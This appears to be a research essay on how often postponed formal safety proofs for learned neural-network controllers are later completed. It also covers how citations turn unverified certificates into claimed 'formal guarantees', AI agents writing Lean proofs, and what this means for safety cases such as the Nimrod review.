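Deadlines probably matter more than page limits. Chen and Gurevych note that authors often have very little time between acceptance and the final version, and may have promised too much under pressure. They add that some may try what they promised, get a negative or inconclusive result, and leave it out.

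A failed attempt at a proof is especially easy to leave unpublished. A counterexample is a clear result, and Bak and Tran built a paper around theirs. But if a verifier runs for a week and returns "unknown", researchers have learned little about the controller and have little to publish. Such failures do get published alongside successes, as when Ivanov and colleagues reported that they could verify nothing with 61 Lidar rays. Nobody knows how many failures go unpublished, and when one does, readers can't tell that anyone tried to prove the guarantee.

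### Honest limits and other people's proofs

An unfinished plan is not necessarily a broken promise. Nearly half of the statements that Boriceanu and colleagues collected concern a weakness of the paper they appear in, which readers benefit from knowing. Authors might write fewer such statements if they feared that each one would count against them. Chen and Gurevych raise the same worry about their own proposal, a checklist to remind authors of what they promised reviewers.

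Other researchers also carry out much of the announced work. Boriceanu and colleagues found no shared author in 93 per cent of follow-ups, and in the smaller security study, six of the seven publications that carried out a suggestion came from different authors. Other researchers may therefore still prove a guarantee that its original authors have dropped, provided they can get access to the system.

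The code needed to check a paper's claims is often difficult to get. Collberg and Proebsting began their study after they thought they had found a way to defeat the analysis in a security paper. The paper's authors did not send the code, and one replied that they had "few recollections of the work". The university said it could find no copy, then asked for more than $2,200 to search for and release the authors' emails. Collberg and Proebsting gave up without confirming or refuting the paper's claim. In the full study, their team could obtain and build the code for only 48 per cent of the eligible papers, even with no time limit.

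Access then improved for some years. Zhou, Brunke and Tao (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, report that the share of papers with code at least doubled between 2016 and 2021 at major machine-learning, robotics and control conferences. But *Position* (2026) reports that the share fell in 2025 at all five of the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences it examined, and that the decline began in 2023 at two of them. The share of papers with public model weights, the numbers that training produces, also fell, though less sharply.

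When a paper postpones a guarantee, the network's weights matter more than the code, because a proof about a retrained network would not settle the claim about the original one.

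## An estimate of how many postponed guarantees are completed

No published study appears to measure how often researchers complete postponed guarantees. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found none. The closest substitute is the 45 per cent follow-up rate that Boriceanu and colleagues found for limitations in language-processing papers. That rate includes partial fixes, so it overstates how many limitations were fully resolved.

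Reviews of the field do not track whether individual promises are kept. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) sorted 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 by method and listed the remaining challenges. Newcomb and Ochoa's review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (February 2026), narrowed 916 papers to 46 and named scaling to large models and limited real-world validation as persistent gaps. Their quality checklist covers whether a paper discusses its limitations, but not whether anyone later removed them. They also excluded papers that never mention "formal verification" or "formal methods", so they would have missed some papers that call a controller safe without proving it.

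An estimate therefore needs a fresh count. The one below is small and illustrative, and it turned out too small to support a percentage.

### Rules and candidates

A paper qualifies if it appeared between 2018 and 2022, presents a learned controller or certificate, and states that some proof is missing and left to later work. A paper that lacks a proof but doesn't promise one does not qualify.

The candidates came from searches for learned Lyapunov and barrier functions and from the cases in earlier sections. The sample is not neutral, because some of the papers were known in advance and two others turned up only because the search wording was close to their titles. The aim was ten to fifteen qualifying papers, but only four met the conditions.

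Three of the four were mentioned earlier. Ivanov and colleagues deferred developing a racing-car controller that tolerates missing Lidar rays. Dawson, Qin and colleagues hoped to return to verifying their trained certificates, and Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues hoped to extend their theory to sensor noise.

The fourth and oldest is *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), in which Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues proved that a car steered by a neural network stays within a safe distance of its path. They simulated the car from random starting states and used a linear program to find a quadratic function W that fell along every simulated trajectory. They then used the solver dReal to search for a state where W did not fall. From each counterexample they ran a new simulation, then solved the linear program again. When dReal found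 no more counterexamples, they set the edge of a barrier function at a level of W that enclosed every permitted starting state and no unsafe one.

The method handled controllers with a thousand neurons, which was impressive for 2018. But the car had only two state variables (its distance from the path and its heading error), drove at constant speed and followed a straight line. Tuncali and colleagues cautioned that they had "not yet applied" the method to real-world designs and so had not encountered the scaling problems those designs would bring.

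| Paper | Postponed proof | Later work found | By whom | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuncali and colleagues, 2018 | Safety of real-world vehicle designs | Proofs for a small racing car with a different network | Ivanov and colleagues, another group | 2 years | Reduced system, on a generous reading |
| Ivanov and colleagues, 2020 | Safety of a racing car when Lidar rays are missing | None | – | – | No proof found |
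| Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021 | Validity of the trained certificates for seven machines | Safety proof for a newly trained spacecraft network | Zhang and colleagues, another group | 2 years | Reduced system, on a generous reading |
| Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022 | Safety of a Lidar robot with sensor noise | None | – | – | No proof found |

None of the four postponed guarantees was completed in the strict sense, which requires the same system and the same property. At most two were completed in the loose sense, which also accepts a reduced system. A sceptical reader could reject both, because the racing-car proofs covered a heavily simplified case and the spacecraft had a different task.

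These outcomes are provisional because the later work in the table comes from the verification papers described in earlier sections, not from a search of everything that cites the four papers. A guarantee marked "no proof found" may therefore not be open, since a proof could exist in work the table doesn't cover.

The 2018 promise is also hard to score because it specifies no particular vehicle to verify, so nobody could complete it in the strict sense. Some researchers then returned to the same simple car. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) used the same two equations, with the speed set to 1, and trained the controller and the barrier function together. Their controller had five neurons in its hidden layer.

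### Why the tally has no percentage

A share of a small sample says little about the rate in the whole literature. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how little. If a share p of n papers kept their promise, the interval runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Suppose that 3 of 12 papers had been completed, so that p is 0.25. The middle of the interval is then 0.311 and its half-width is 0.222, which gives a range from about 9 to 53 per cent. Completion could be rare, or it could happen more often than not. With 30 of 120 papers the same share would give about 18 to 33 per cent, which would be useful to know.

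The formula also assumes that the papers are a random sample of all postponed guarantees. There are four papers, and they were partly known in advance, so an interval would look far more precise than the evidence allows.

Dawson and colleagues' survey of learned certificates could provide a better sample. It covers the field from a first proposal in 1994, through small demonstrations in the 2000s, to its revival from 2018 onwards, and identifies which groups used a solver to verify their certificates. Somebody could look for postponed proofs in every paper the survey lists, then check all the papers that cite those papers to see whether the proofs were delivered. The list ends in early 2022, so each promise would have had more than four years to be kept.

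### Missing proofs that nobody promised

The count excludes papers that omit a proof without saying that anyone will supply it later. These omissions may be more common than explicit postponements and are at least as likely to mislead.

*Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) is a good example because it correctly explains what a proof would take. It trains a barrier function and a Lyapunov-like function on sampled states, but acknowledges that training doesn't guarantee the functions are valid and that a verification step is necessary. The verification step is the grid check from the first section, whose margin depends on L, the limit on how fast the checked quantity can change.

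The paper sets the margin to 0.0001 instead of calculating it from L, and checks 500 points. The pendulum in its first experiment has angles from −π to π and speeds from −5 to 5. If 500 points form an even square grid over that area, some states are about 0.25 away from the nearest point. The check is then a proof only if the quantity changes by no more than 0.0004 per unit of distance, which is implausibly flat for a function that has to separate safe states from unsafe ones. If it changed by 1 per unit, the same margin would require about three billion points. The cart balancing a pole has four state variables, so an even grid of 500 points would have fewer than five along each axis.

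The paper nevertheless describes the pendulum's two functions as a provable guarantee of safety and stability. Shi and colleagues object that this work assumed a limit L without computing it in practice.

*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2022) is more candid about its results. It studies a drone that balances a pendulum on top, with ten relevant state variables. A barrier function is valid only if, at every state on the edge of its region, the motors are strong enough to keep the drone inside. The researchers sampled states on the edge and found that this was true at 99 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for a function designed by hand. In simulation, between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent of runs stayed inside the region.

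The remaining 1 per cent of edge states are counterexamples, so the trained function is not a valid barrier function and nobody can later prove that it is. The drone could still be safe, because it can leave the region without tipping over, and somebody might still prove safety for a smaller region. The paper calls its function "virtually" free of counterexamples. Its planned work includes uncertain models and more machines, but not a proof.

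Chang and Gao (2021) open *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* by saying that the lack of stability guarantees limits the practical use of learned controllers. Both had worked on *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which put a solver inside the training procedure. In the 2021 paper, they trained controllers by trial and error without using the machine's equations, so a solver had nothing to check. They estimated the stable region from samples with the help of the theory of almost Lyapunov functions.

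Two later papers make open promises but fall outside the period. *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) verifies a region for a pendulum and says its authors "will study" how to verify systems with more state variables. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) says only that its authors "may address" the problem of scale.

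| Paper | What lacks a proof | What happened later | Why the count omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 | That aircraft following the 45 ACAS Xu networks do not collide | Bak and Tran refuted it after 5 years | Before 2018 |
| Chang and colleagues, 2020 | Exact stability conditions for a ducted fan and jointed robots | A 2025 method tried a ducted fan but did not prove it stable | No explicit promise found |
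| *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, 2020 | That the conditions hold between 500 checked points | Not searched | No explicit promise found |
| Dai and colleagues, 2021 | Stability under the quadrotors' own equations | Yang and colleagues, partly the same people, proved it after 3 years for a retrained planar quadrotor | No explicit promise found |
| Chang and Gao, 2021 | A stable region estimated from samples | Not searched | No explicit promise found |
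| Dawson and colleagues, 2022 survey | A spacecraft barrier function trained on 100,000 points | Zhang and colleagues verified smaller networks for a very similar task after 1 year | No explicit promise found |
| *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, 2022 | A barrier function for a drone with a pendulum | The paper's own samples contain counterexamples | No explicit promise found |
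| Wei and colleagues, 2023 | Stability of two larger systems | No proof found | After 2022 |
| *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, 2024 | Stability of machines with more state variables | Not searched | After 2022 |

Six of these papers fall within the period. Adding them to the four would bring the total to ten, but nobody has looked for follow-ups to two of them, so a percentage would still be misleading. The six do suggest that when later researchers delivered something, they did it for a new network, and that nobody fixed the networks that had been shown to be faulty.

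The survey's spacecraft is the clearest case. Its barrier function was a network with two layers of 256 neurons, far larger than the network with three layers of 32 that Zhang and colleagues handled a year later.

### Papers that delivered at once

The count also leaves out papers that prove their own result, so it does not measure the share of learned controllers without a proof. Zhao and colleagues trained their first controller and barrier function for the simple car until the penalty on the sampled states was zero, but the pair failed formal verification. They retrained both networks with a stricter margin, and the second pair passed. A research group that stopped after the first training run would have published an unverified certificate.

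Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) also completed their proof in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*. They studied systems subject to random disturbances, so their guarantee is a lower limit on the probability of staying safe for a given number of steps. For a vehicle model, they proved a limit of 87 per cent, whereas an older polynomial-based method either proved nothing or ran out of computing resources. Their network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They report that solver-based methods had previously handled about 20 to 30 neurons in two or three layers, which helps explain why so many of their contemporaries left the proof out.

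### Which way the count is likely to be wrong

Recent promises have had less time to be fulfilled, but this matters less here because even the newest paper in the count is four years old. When Boriceanu and colleagues found a follow-up to a future-work statement, it had appeared within four years in 76 per cent of cases. If proofs arrived on that schedule, most of those that will ever come would have appeared already. Proofs probably take longer, though. The refutation of the ACAS Xu promise took five years, and 18 per cent of the follow-ups in the language-processing data took more than ten.

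A search can easily miss a follow-up, especially a strict one. In the clearest example of researchers checking somebody else's original networks, Yang and colleagues rechecked models from *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. They published the recheck among the experiments of a paper about their own method, and neither its title nor its summary would lead a reader to it. Other rechecks may be in appendices and student theses, so the true strict rate could well be above zero.

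A citation is also poor evidence that a postponed guarantee was completed. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper about the drone and its pendulum, but they verified different machines, each with at most eight state variables.

The prominence of well-known papers biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Researchers are more likely to check a well-known paper with public code, and a search finds well-known papers first. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have had nine years of attention because they are widely available. A postponed proof in an obscure paper without code is unlikely to be completed or refuted, and a sample like this one would seldom include it.

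Silent postponements probably bias the result upwards too. Authors who admit that a proof is missing at least tell others what to work on, but where a paper describes 500 checked points as a guarantee, other researchers may see nothing left to prove.

### Benchmarks as a second measure

A fixed set of test problems would avoid the difficulty of choosing papers. The yearly ARCH competition compares tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and since 2019 it has had a category for systems controlled by neural networks. Its reports give results for each problem, so comparing them year by year would show which problems stayed unsolved and for how long. Such a comparison could confirm or correct the tally, but this estimate does not include one.

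The completion rate for competition problems would probably be higher than the rate for promises in papers, because a competition publishes the exact network and property, and developers benefit from being first to solve a problem. Promises in papers often have neither advantage.

A smaller benchmark shows how fast progress can be under those conditions. In 2025 Taheri and colleagues published BarrierBench, a collection of systems that need a barrier function, and reported ten as unsolved. About a year later, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) solved eight of the ten, using certificates that are ordinary formulas, not neural networks.

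Benchmarks are also biased, since people tend to pick problems their tools can handle. When Cao and colleagues gathered 233 test systems from the literature and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, only 80 remained, including seven of the 29 that nominally had five or more state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* similarly notes that the size of networks in published work depends heavily on what the available verifier can handle.

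The same study by Cao and colleagues shows that calling a guarantee "completed" can also overstate what was proved. They ran five existing methods on 51 systems. The methods verified 19 by their own standards, which sometimes excluded a neighbourhood of the target or allowed a numerical tolerance. Under the exact conditions, 11 of the 19 passed, four were inconclusive and four failed. The method of Vertovec and colleagues did best in this respect. It could handle eight systems and verified certificates for four, all of which passed under the exact conditions. A follow-up that proves a slightly relaxed condition is useful, but it belongs in the loose tally.

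### Proofs written by AI

AI agents can now write long machine-checked proofs, so the record from 2018 to 2022 may be a poor guide to the next few years. The study by Cao and colleagues is the most direct evidence of this for certificates. In their system, a language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where needed, the controller. Solvers then try to prove each condition. If the solvers fail, a second AI agent writes a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. The agent cannot change the statement it has to prove, and the system rejects proofs with gaps or extra assumptions.

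One of their examples is small enough to follow. The machine obeys

x1' = x2 + u0

x2' = −0.3x1 − 0.2(1 + cos x1)x2 − 0.1x1³ + u1

with both commands between −1 and 1. It starts within 0.6 of the centre and must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the commands u0 = −x1/(1 + x1²) and u1 = −x2/(1 + x2²), together with the barrier function

W = 1 − x1² − x2².

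The safe side is W ≥ 0, which is the disc of radius 1 around the centre. Solvers quickly confirmed that the commands stay within their limits, that every starting state lies inside this disc and that every unsafe state lies outside it. None of the four solvers confirmed the last condition, that W rises everywhere on the circle W = 0, which would stop the machine from crossing it. Two cannot handle the cosine, a third needs bounds on the variables, which this problem lacks, and the fourth ran out of time after 30 seconds.

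The agent's first two Lean proofs failed on technical errors, and the third passed. It rewrites the rate of change on the circle as

W' = 2x1²/(1 + x1²) + 2x2²/(1 + x2²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x1²)x1x2 + 0.4(1 + cos x1)x2².

On the circle, x1² + x2² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1 and the first two terms add up to at least 1. The product x1x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative. W' is therefore at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and the machine stays inside.

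Across the whole benchmark of 105 systems, the combination of solvers and Lean verified 81. Cao and colleagues then took those 81 certificates and gave each method the same conditions to prove:

| Method | Verified, polynomial systems | Verified, other systems | Average time, polynomial | Average time, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers alone | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 | 1.7 seconds | 8.3 seconds |
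| Lean alone | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 | 8.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Both | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 | 2.5 seconds | 4 minutes |

The score in the last row is perfect partly because the researchers selected certificates that the combination had already verified. The gain over solvers alone is still informative, since Lean supplied the missing proofs for 22 certificates, all for systems with terms such as sines and cosines. The run on all 105 systems took two and a half hours.

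The agent needed good feedback to repair broken proofs. It repaired 1 of 26 when told only that a proof had failed, and 21 when given an explanation of the error, the remaining goal and relevant lemmas.

### Two different costs

To prove a guarantee for a learned controller, somebody has to find an argument and write it down in full detail, and a computer has to work through all the remaining cases. AI agents have made finding and writing the argument much easier. They have done less to reduce the computation, which stopped most of the verification efforts in earlier sections.

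For formulas, the study by Cao and colleagues separates the two rather well. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition increased the number of verified certificates from 58 to 59, while written arguments added 22 proofs.

A neural network with hundreds of neurons is also a formula, but it has hundreds of terms whose sizes came from training, and usually no short inequality bounds them all. A verifier has to split the state space into boxes and check each one. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* reports that its method's memory use and computing time grow exponentially with the number of state variables. If a verifier needs a million boxes for a machine with six state variables, it needs the square of that, a trillion, for twelve variables at the same fineness. A computer that checks a million boxes per minute would finish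 the first job in a minute and the second in almost two years.

Writing the check in Lean would not help. Lean took about 300 times as long as the solvers on polynomial systems, so using it for every box would make the larger job infeasible.

An agent might indirectly reduce the computation needed by improving the verifier or choosing a certificate that is easier to check. Human researchers have made large gains this way. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, for example, cuts verification time by bounding the network's second and third derivatives, which gives tighter bounds on its output, and by running the search on graphics processors. Agents that write good code could plausibly find more such improvements, but none of these studies tests whether they do.

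Other obstacles are unrelated to either cost. The Lidar robot and the racing car would still need a realistic mathematical description of what their sensors return. An AI agent can draft one, but someone has to compare it with real corridors. For the safety half of the 2021 Segway and satellite certificates, the remaining work is mostly adapting an existing verifier, which an AI agent is well suited to do if someone still has the trained weights.

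AI will probably raise the loose completion rate well before the strict one. The certificates by Cao and colleagues are new formulas, often with new controllers, and they do not verify the neural networks in older papers. If an agent can produce a verified controller for a similar machine in an afternoon, few researchers will have a reason to verify a neural network from 2021 unless it is already in use.

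## How unfinished guarantees come to be cited as established

If nobody verifies an old network, most readers will know it only through the papers that cite it. A citation often reduces a paper to one clause, which can easily omit the conditions on a guarantee. This can happen even when the original paper states what remains unproved, as it did with the 2021 paper on combined Lyapunov and barrier functions.

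### From a theorem to "formal guarantees"

The central theorem of Dawson and colleagues begins "If V(x) is a CLBF", where CLBF stands for control Lyapunov barrier function. The proof that such a function makes a controller safe and stable is sound, but nobody has shown that any of the trained functions is a CLBF.

The abstract omits this condition and describes a way to build controllers "with safety and stability guarantees". The introduction adds that the method learns certificates "with explicit robustness guarantees". The paper concedes at the end of the section on training that simulation results cannot replace rigorous verification. The plainest statement is in the supplement, after the list of references: "we do not claim to have exhaustively verified our learned rCLBFs" (the r stands for "robust").

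Three of the 2021 paper's four authors then wrote the survey of learned certificates. In discussing machines whose mass or inertia is uncertain, Dawson and colleagues cite the 2021 paper and write that robust certificates "exist to guarantee safety and stability despite this uncertainty". The sentence is strictly about a kind of function, and the theorem supports it. But a reader who follows the citation to find such a function will find only unverified ones.

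The survey's abstract makes a stronger claim than its body. The abstract describes "data-driven proofs that guarantee the safety and stability of the learned control system", but the body explains that a network with no violations on its training points offers "only statistical evidence of validity". The introduction also calls a method that steers more than 1,000 agents at once "provably safe", but the section on verification uses the same work as an example of probabilistic methods, which give "relatively soft guarantees".

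In November 2026, Ravula and Ramesh's *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* cited the 2021 paper and the survey together, stating that Dawson and colleagues "learn neural Lyapunov-barrier functions with formal guarantees". Neither abstract uses the word "formal". By then, a conditional theorem and a set of unverified networks were being cited as a finished result.

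The sequence does not prove that the survey caused the error, since Ravula and Ramesh could have taken the idea from the 2021 abstract alone. Their next sentence lists work on "the reliability of learned certificates", including the exact verification by Zhang and colleagues, so they also know that learned certificates can be wrong.

The loose wording did not affect their results either. They trained a barrier function to help a robot arm plan movements around an obstacle, then tested every plan in a separate geometric simulator. With one fixed obstacle and the best setting, 82 per cent of the plans were free of collisions, compared with 68 per cent for the best version of the older method. But they suggest that other techniques "could further strengthen the formal safety guarantees", although they had not verified their barrier function and almost one plan in five hit the obstacle. Citing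 their paper for its formal guarantees would repeat the same mistake about a different network.

### Citations that keep the condition

An accurate description need not be much longer. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) mentions a wide literature on learning barrier functions and adds that "these works do not formally verify their properties". Ravula and Ramesh could have written "with guarantees if the learned function is valid", which is only a few words longer than what they published.

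*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) contains both a careful description and a looser one. It discusses Neural Lander, a method that lands a drone using a neural network to predict air disturbances near the ground. The method's stability proof assumes that the network's prediction error never exceeds a fixed limit. El Mabsout calls this the method's strongest assumption and wants further study of whether it is fair, since the network must also predict well in situations absent from its training data.

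El Mabsout is less exact about *Neural Lyapunov Control*, the method that put a solver inside the training procedure. He credits it with "full stability guarantees with respect to the dynamical model". The reference to the model preserves an important condition, because the proof is about equations and not a physical machine. But the survey does not mention that the solver skipped a small region around the target, or that the conditions were relaxed for more complicated machines.

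The original proof leaves out a region of states nearest the target, and ε sets the size of that region. The region seems to have disappeared when El Mabsout adapted the formula. In the survey, ε is instead a value that V must exceed, which is impossible at the target, where V is zero. Anyone who learned the method from this formula would not know that the original proof excludes those states.

### Four descriptions of the ACAS Xu proofs

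The abstract of the Reluplex paper was modest. In it, Katz and colleagues wrote that they had tested their verifier on a "prototype" and that it could "prove properties of networks", but they made no claim about whether aircraft would stay apart.

Later works describe this result with varying care. *DeepSafe* (2017) used Reluplex to check the robustness of neural networks. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) are systematic reviews. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers how machine learning could meet certification requirements.

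| Citing work | How it describes the result | What Katz and colleagues reported |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSafe* | Reluplex worked on "a real-world family of deep neural networks" | The networks were a prototype |
| *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* | Reluplex verified "the safety property of a DNN for the prototype of ACAS Xu" | Ten properties, some of them false or undecided for some networks |
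| *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* | Reluplex appears under "formal guarantees on the safety of those applications" | Properties of the networks alone |
| *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* | Names individual properties, such as no strong alert when the intruder is vertically distant | Reluplex timed out on the matching property |

"Real-world" is only a mild exaggeration, because US regulators were exploring a version of the system with such networks at about that time. The 2019 review is more misleading, although it keeps the word "prototype". "The safety property" suggests that there was a single property, which amounted to safety. Reluplex proved nothing about the aircraft's flight paths, but the same passage gives always staying within a safe region as an example of a safety property, so a newcomer would naturally conclude that Reluplex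 had proved this about the aircraft.

The introductory sentence in the 2021 review is about guarantees on the safety of applications, but the entry on Reluplex describes it accurately enough, as a tool that verifies the robustness of a certain type of network. The framing would mislead only someone who skims, though people often skim a long review.

The white paper takes the best approach of the four because it lists individual properties, which lets a reader judge how much they cover. It would have been better still if it had given the outcome for each one. A reader would probably assume that Reluplex had proved the property about vertically distant intruders, but it had not.

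All four appeared before 2022, when Bak and Tran published the collisions they had found, so none could have mentioned them. But the limits of the proofs were already clear in 2017, when Katz and colleagues left proving that the networks' advice prevents collisions to later work.

Writing in 2024 with hindsight, Teuber and colleagues put "verified" in quotation marks when they describe the earlier safety results, and they limit those results to "some properties". They explain that analyses of a network in isolation "alone cannot justify the safety" of the controlled system, and they report that other researchers have since found near mid-air collisions. Their account is enough for a reader to understand what the proofs did and did not establish.

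These examples do not show how often authors misdescribe an unfinished guarantee. Measuring that rate would require collecting every paper that cites a given work, or a random sample of them, and having at least two people independently classify each citing sentence. The 2021 paper would be a good subject because its disclaimer is so explicit.

### Evidence from other fields

Researchers in other fields have studied how repeated citation can make a weak claim look strong. The best-known example is Greenberg's 2009 study of how citations built up an unfounded medical belief. *How click-bait was transformed into “fact” through poor academic referencing practices* (Harzing, 2025) examines the belief that most academic articles are never cited.

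Harzing traces the belief that much academic work goes uncited to three articles. They estimate the uncited share at about half of all articles, three quarters in business and management, and 90 per cent. According to Harzing, two of these sources were news items in *Science* based on poorly executed analyses, or a journalist's report of an unknown presentation. Academics have repeated the figures for 35 years, although recent studies find that few articles go uncited. Harzing blames authors who kept citing the dubious sources and ignored, or even misrepresented, the articles that corrected them.

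This case history shows that a correction can exist for years without reaching the people who repeat the claim. It was written by someone arguing against the belief, so it does not measure how common such errors are. It also differs from the case of learned certificates in two ways. The belief about uncited articles is false, while the safety of the 2021 controllers is only unproved. The correction to the citation figures was in a separate article, whereas the disclaimer about the 2021 certificates is in the paper itself, which should make the error easier to avoid for authors who read past the abstract.

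Retracted papers are a harder test, because a retraction is a public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. In *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science*, Shepperd and Yousefi (2022) analysed the Retraction Watch database as of 16 May 2022, using citation data from Web of Science and Google Scholar. Of the database's 33,955 entries, 2,816 were in computer science. They found new citations to papers that had been retracted long before.

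Some of those citations may be legitimate, since an author can cite a retracted paper to criticise it. Even so, if a formal notice does not stop people from citing a paper, a sentence in a supplement is unlikely to stop them from overstating one. Shepperd and Yousefi also found that 56 per cent of the retracted computer science papers came with little or no information about the reasons for retraction, compared with 26 per cent in other disciplines. Readers of those papers know that something is wrong but cannot tell which claims to discard. Retracted papers also often exist in versions other than the official one, which adds to the problem.

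They advise particular caution with reviews and meta-analyses, which can repeat the errors of the papers they summarise. The same advice applies to surveys of learned controllers, where many later papers may copy the wording of a single careless entry.

Retraction would not solve the problem of unfinished guarantees, though, because the original papers usually contain no false theorem. The 2021 theorems are correct, and no one has shown an error in the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks. When Bak and Tran refuted the larger claim about collisions, Katz and colleagues had nothing to withdraw. The refutation appears only in a separate paper, which readers of the 2017 paper have to know to look for.

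### Do experts read "guarantee" as shorthand?

Specialists could reply that nobody in the field is deceived when a paper says its method learns a Lyapunov or barrier function "with guarantees". In control theory, such a function by definition guarantees stability or safety, so the phrase may only identify the type of method, and a specialist will know to ask whether anyone verified the result.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) provide good evidence for this reply in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. They cite the 2021 paper as work that constructs "controllers with stabilization and safety guarantees". Just before that, they write that a group of methods that learn certificates from data without formal verification "cannot provide rigorous guarantees on the validity of their learned certificates". They evidently understand the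 distinction but still use the short form.

They are also unusually well qualified. They include Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, two of the creators of Reluplex, and their acknowledgments mention Chuchu Fan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper. Their work aims to supply the missing kind of proof. They trained certificates for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock, and used network verifiers to prove them valid. For the largest set of starting positions, they linked five certificates in sequence, which took as little as 5.7 hours.

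The survey's organisation probably explains the wording. It discusses unverified methods under one heading and methods that must reach a goal while avoiding danger under another. The 2021 paper belongs under both, but the survey cites it only under the second, where the warning about verification does not appear. Any survey that sorts papers by task can separate a method from its disclaimer in this way, even if every sentence is written carefully.

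The defence works only for readers who already know which results have been verified. Mandal and colleagues also call their own result a "formal guarantee". Their certificates have passed a verifier, unlike the 2021 certificates, but both are called guarantees. The word "formal" could have marked the difference, but Ravula and Ramesh apply it to the unverified work.

An assessor with no background in control theory might have to decide whether a warehouse robot is safe enough to use. The manufacturer might state in its documents that it trained the controller by an established method "with formal guarantees" and cite the 2021 paper. The assessor could then reasonably, but wrongly, infer that somebody has proved the method's certificates valid and that the proof covers this robot. Even if someone had verified all seven functions from 2021, the manufacturer's function would be a new network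 for a different machine and would need its own proof.

An assessor of a collision-avoidance system could make a more serious mistake. The networks in the ACAS Xu prototype can steer an aircraft into a collision, but an assessor who read the 2019 review could naturally conclude that a verifier had proved the prototype safe.

None of the works discussed here documents a real assessor making either mistake, and a competent one would ask the manufacturer for the proof itself. But an assessor who read only the abstract of the 2021 paper would find a promise of "safety and stability guarantees" and would probably conclude that the manufacturer had cited it correctly.

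## What the record means for trusting safety cases

A company that wants to use a learned controller may cite such guarantees in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An assessor must then decide how much each citation supports the argument. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for operators of British military aircraft, warns against confusing the argument with the report that documents it. A company can produce a long report without having a sound argument.

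### Claims, arguments and evidence

One example in the manual starts from the claim that an aircraft's crew are competent. The argument is that they are qualified, have flown recently enough and pass regular assessments. Each part becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence, such as logbooks for recent flying. But a logbook is good evidence only if somebody keeps it up to date, so the manual also calls for evidence that supervisors check it every month.

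A proof about a neural network concerns one particular file of weights, so the safety case should also show that engineers install that file and repeat the proof whenever they retrain the network.

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The table applies its main elements to an imaginary warehouse robot with a learned barrier function. The terms come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) and Astah's software manual, *Model Elements in GSN*.

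| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The robot never hits an obstacle |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a claim to smaller claims | Argue from a barrier function |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The theorem that a valid barrier function keeps the robot safe |
| Context | The conditions under which to read a claim | A warehouse with a flat floor |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | Each Lidar ray returns the distance to the nearest object |
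| Undeveloped mark, a small hollow diamond | The support for this claim is still missing | The trained function is a valid barrier function |

A diamond in a safety-case diagram openly marks a postponed guarantee. But an author can remove the diamond by listing "the trained function is a valid barrier function" as an assumption, which makes the diagram look finished although nobody has proved anything new. An assessor therefore has to read the assumptions as carefully as the diamonds, and check whether each one describes the robot's surroundings or replaces a missing proof.

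### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reposted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems handed over its work with 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and both included hazard H73, a catastrophic fire started by the hot-air pipe. For many of the hazards, BAE Systems'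 only recommendation was a vague one that further work be done.

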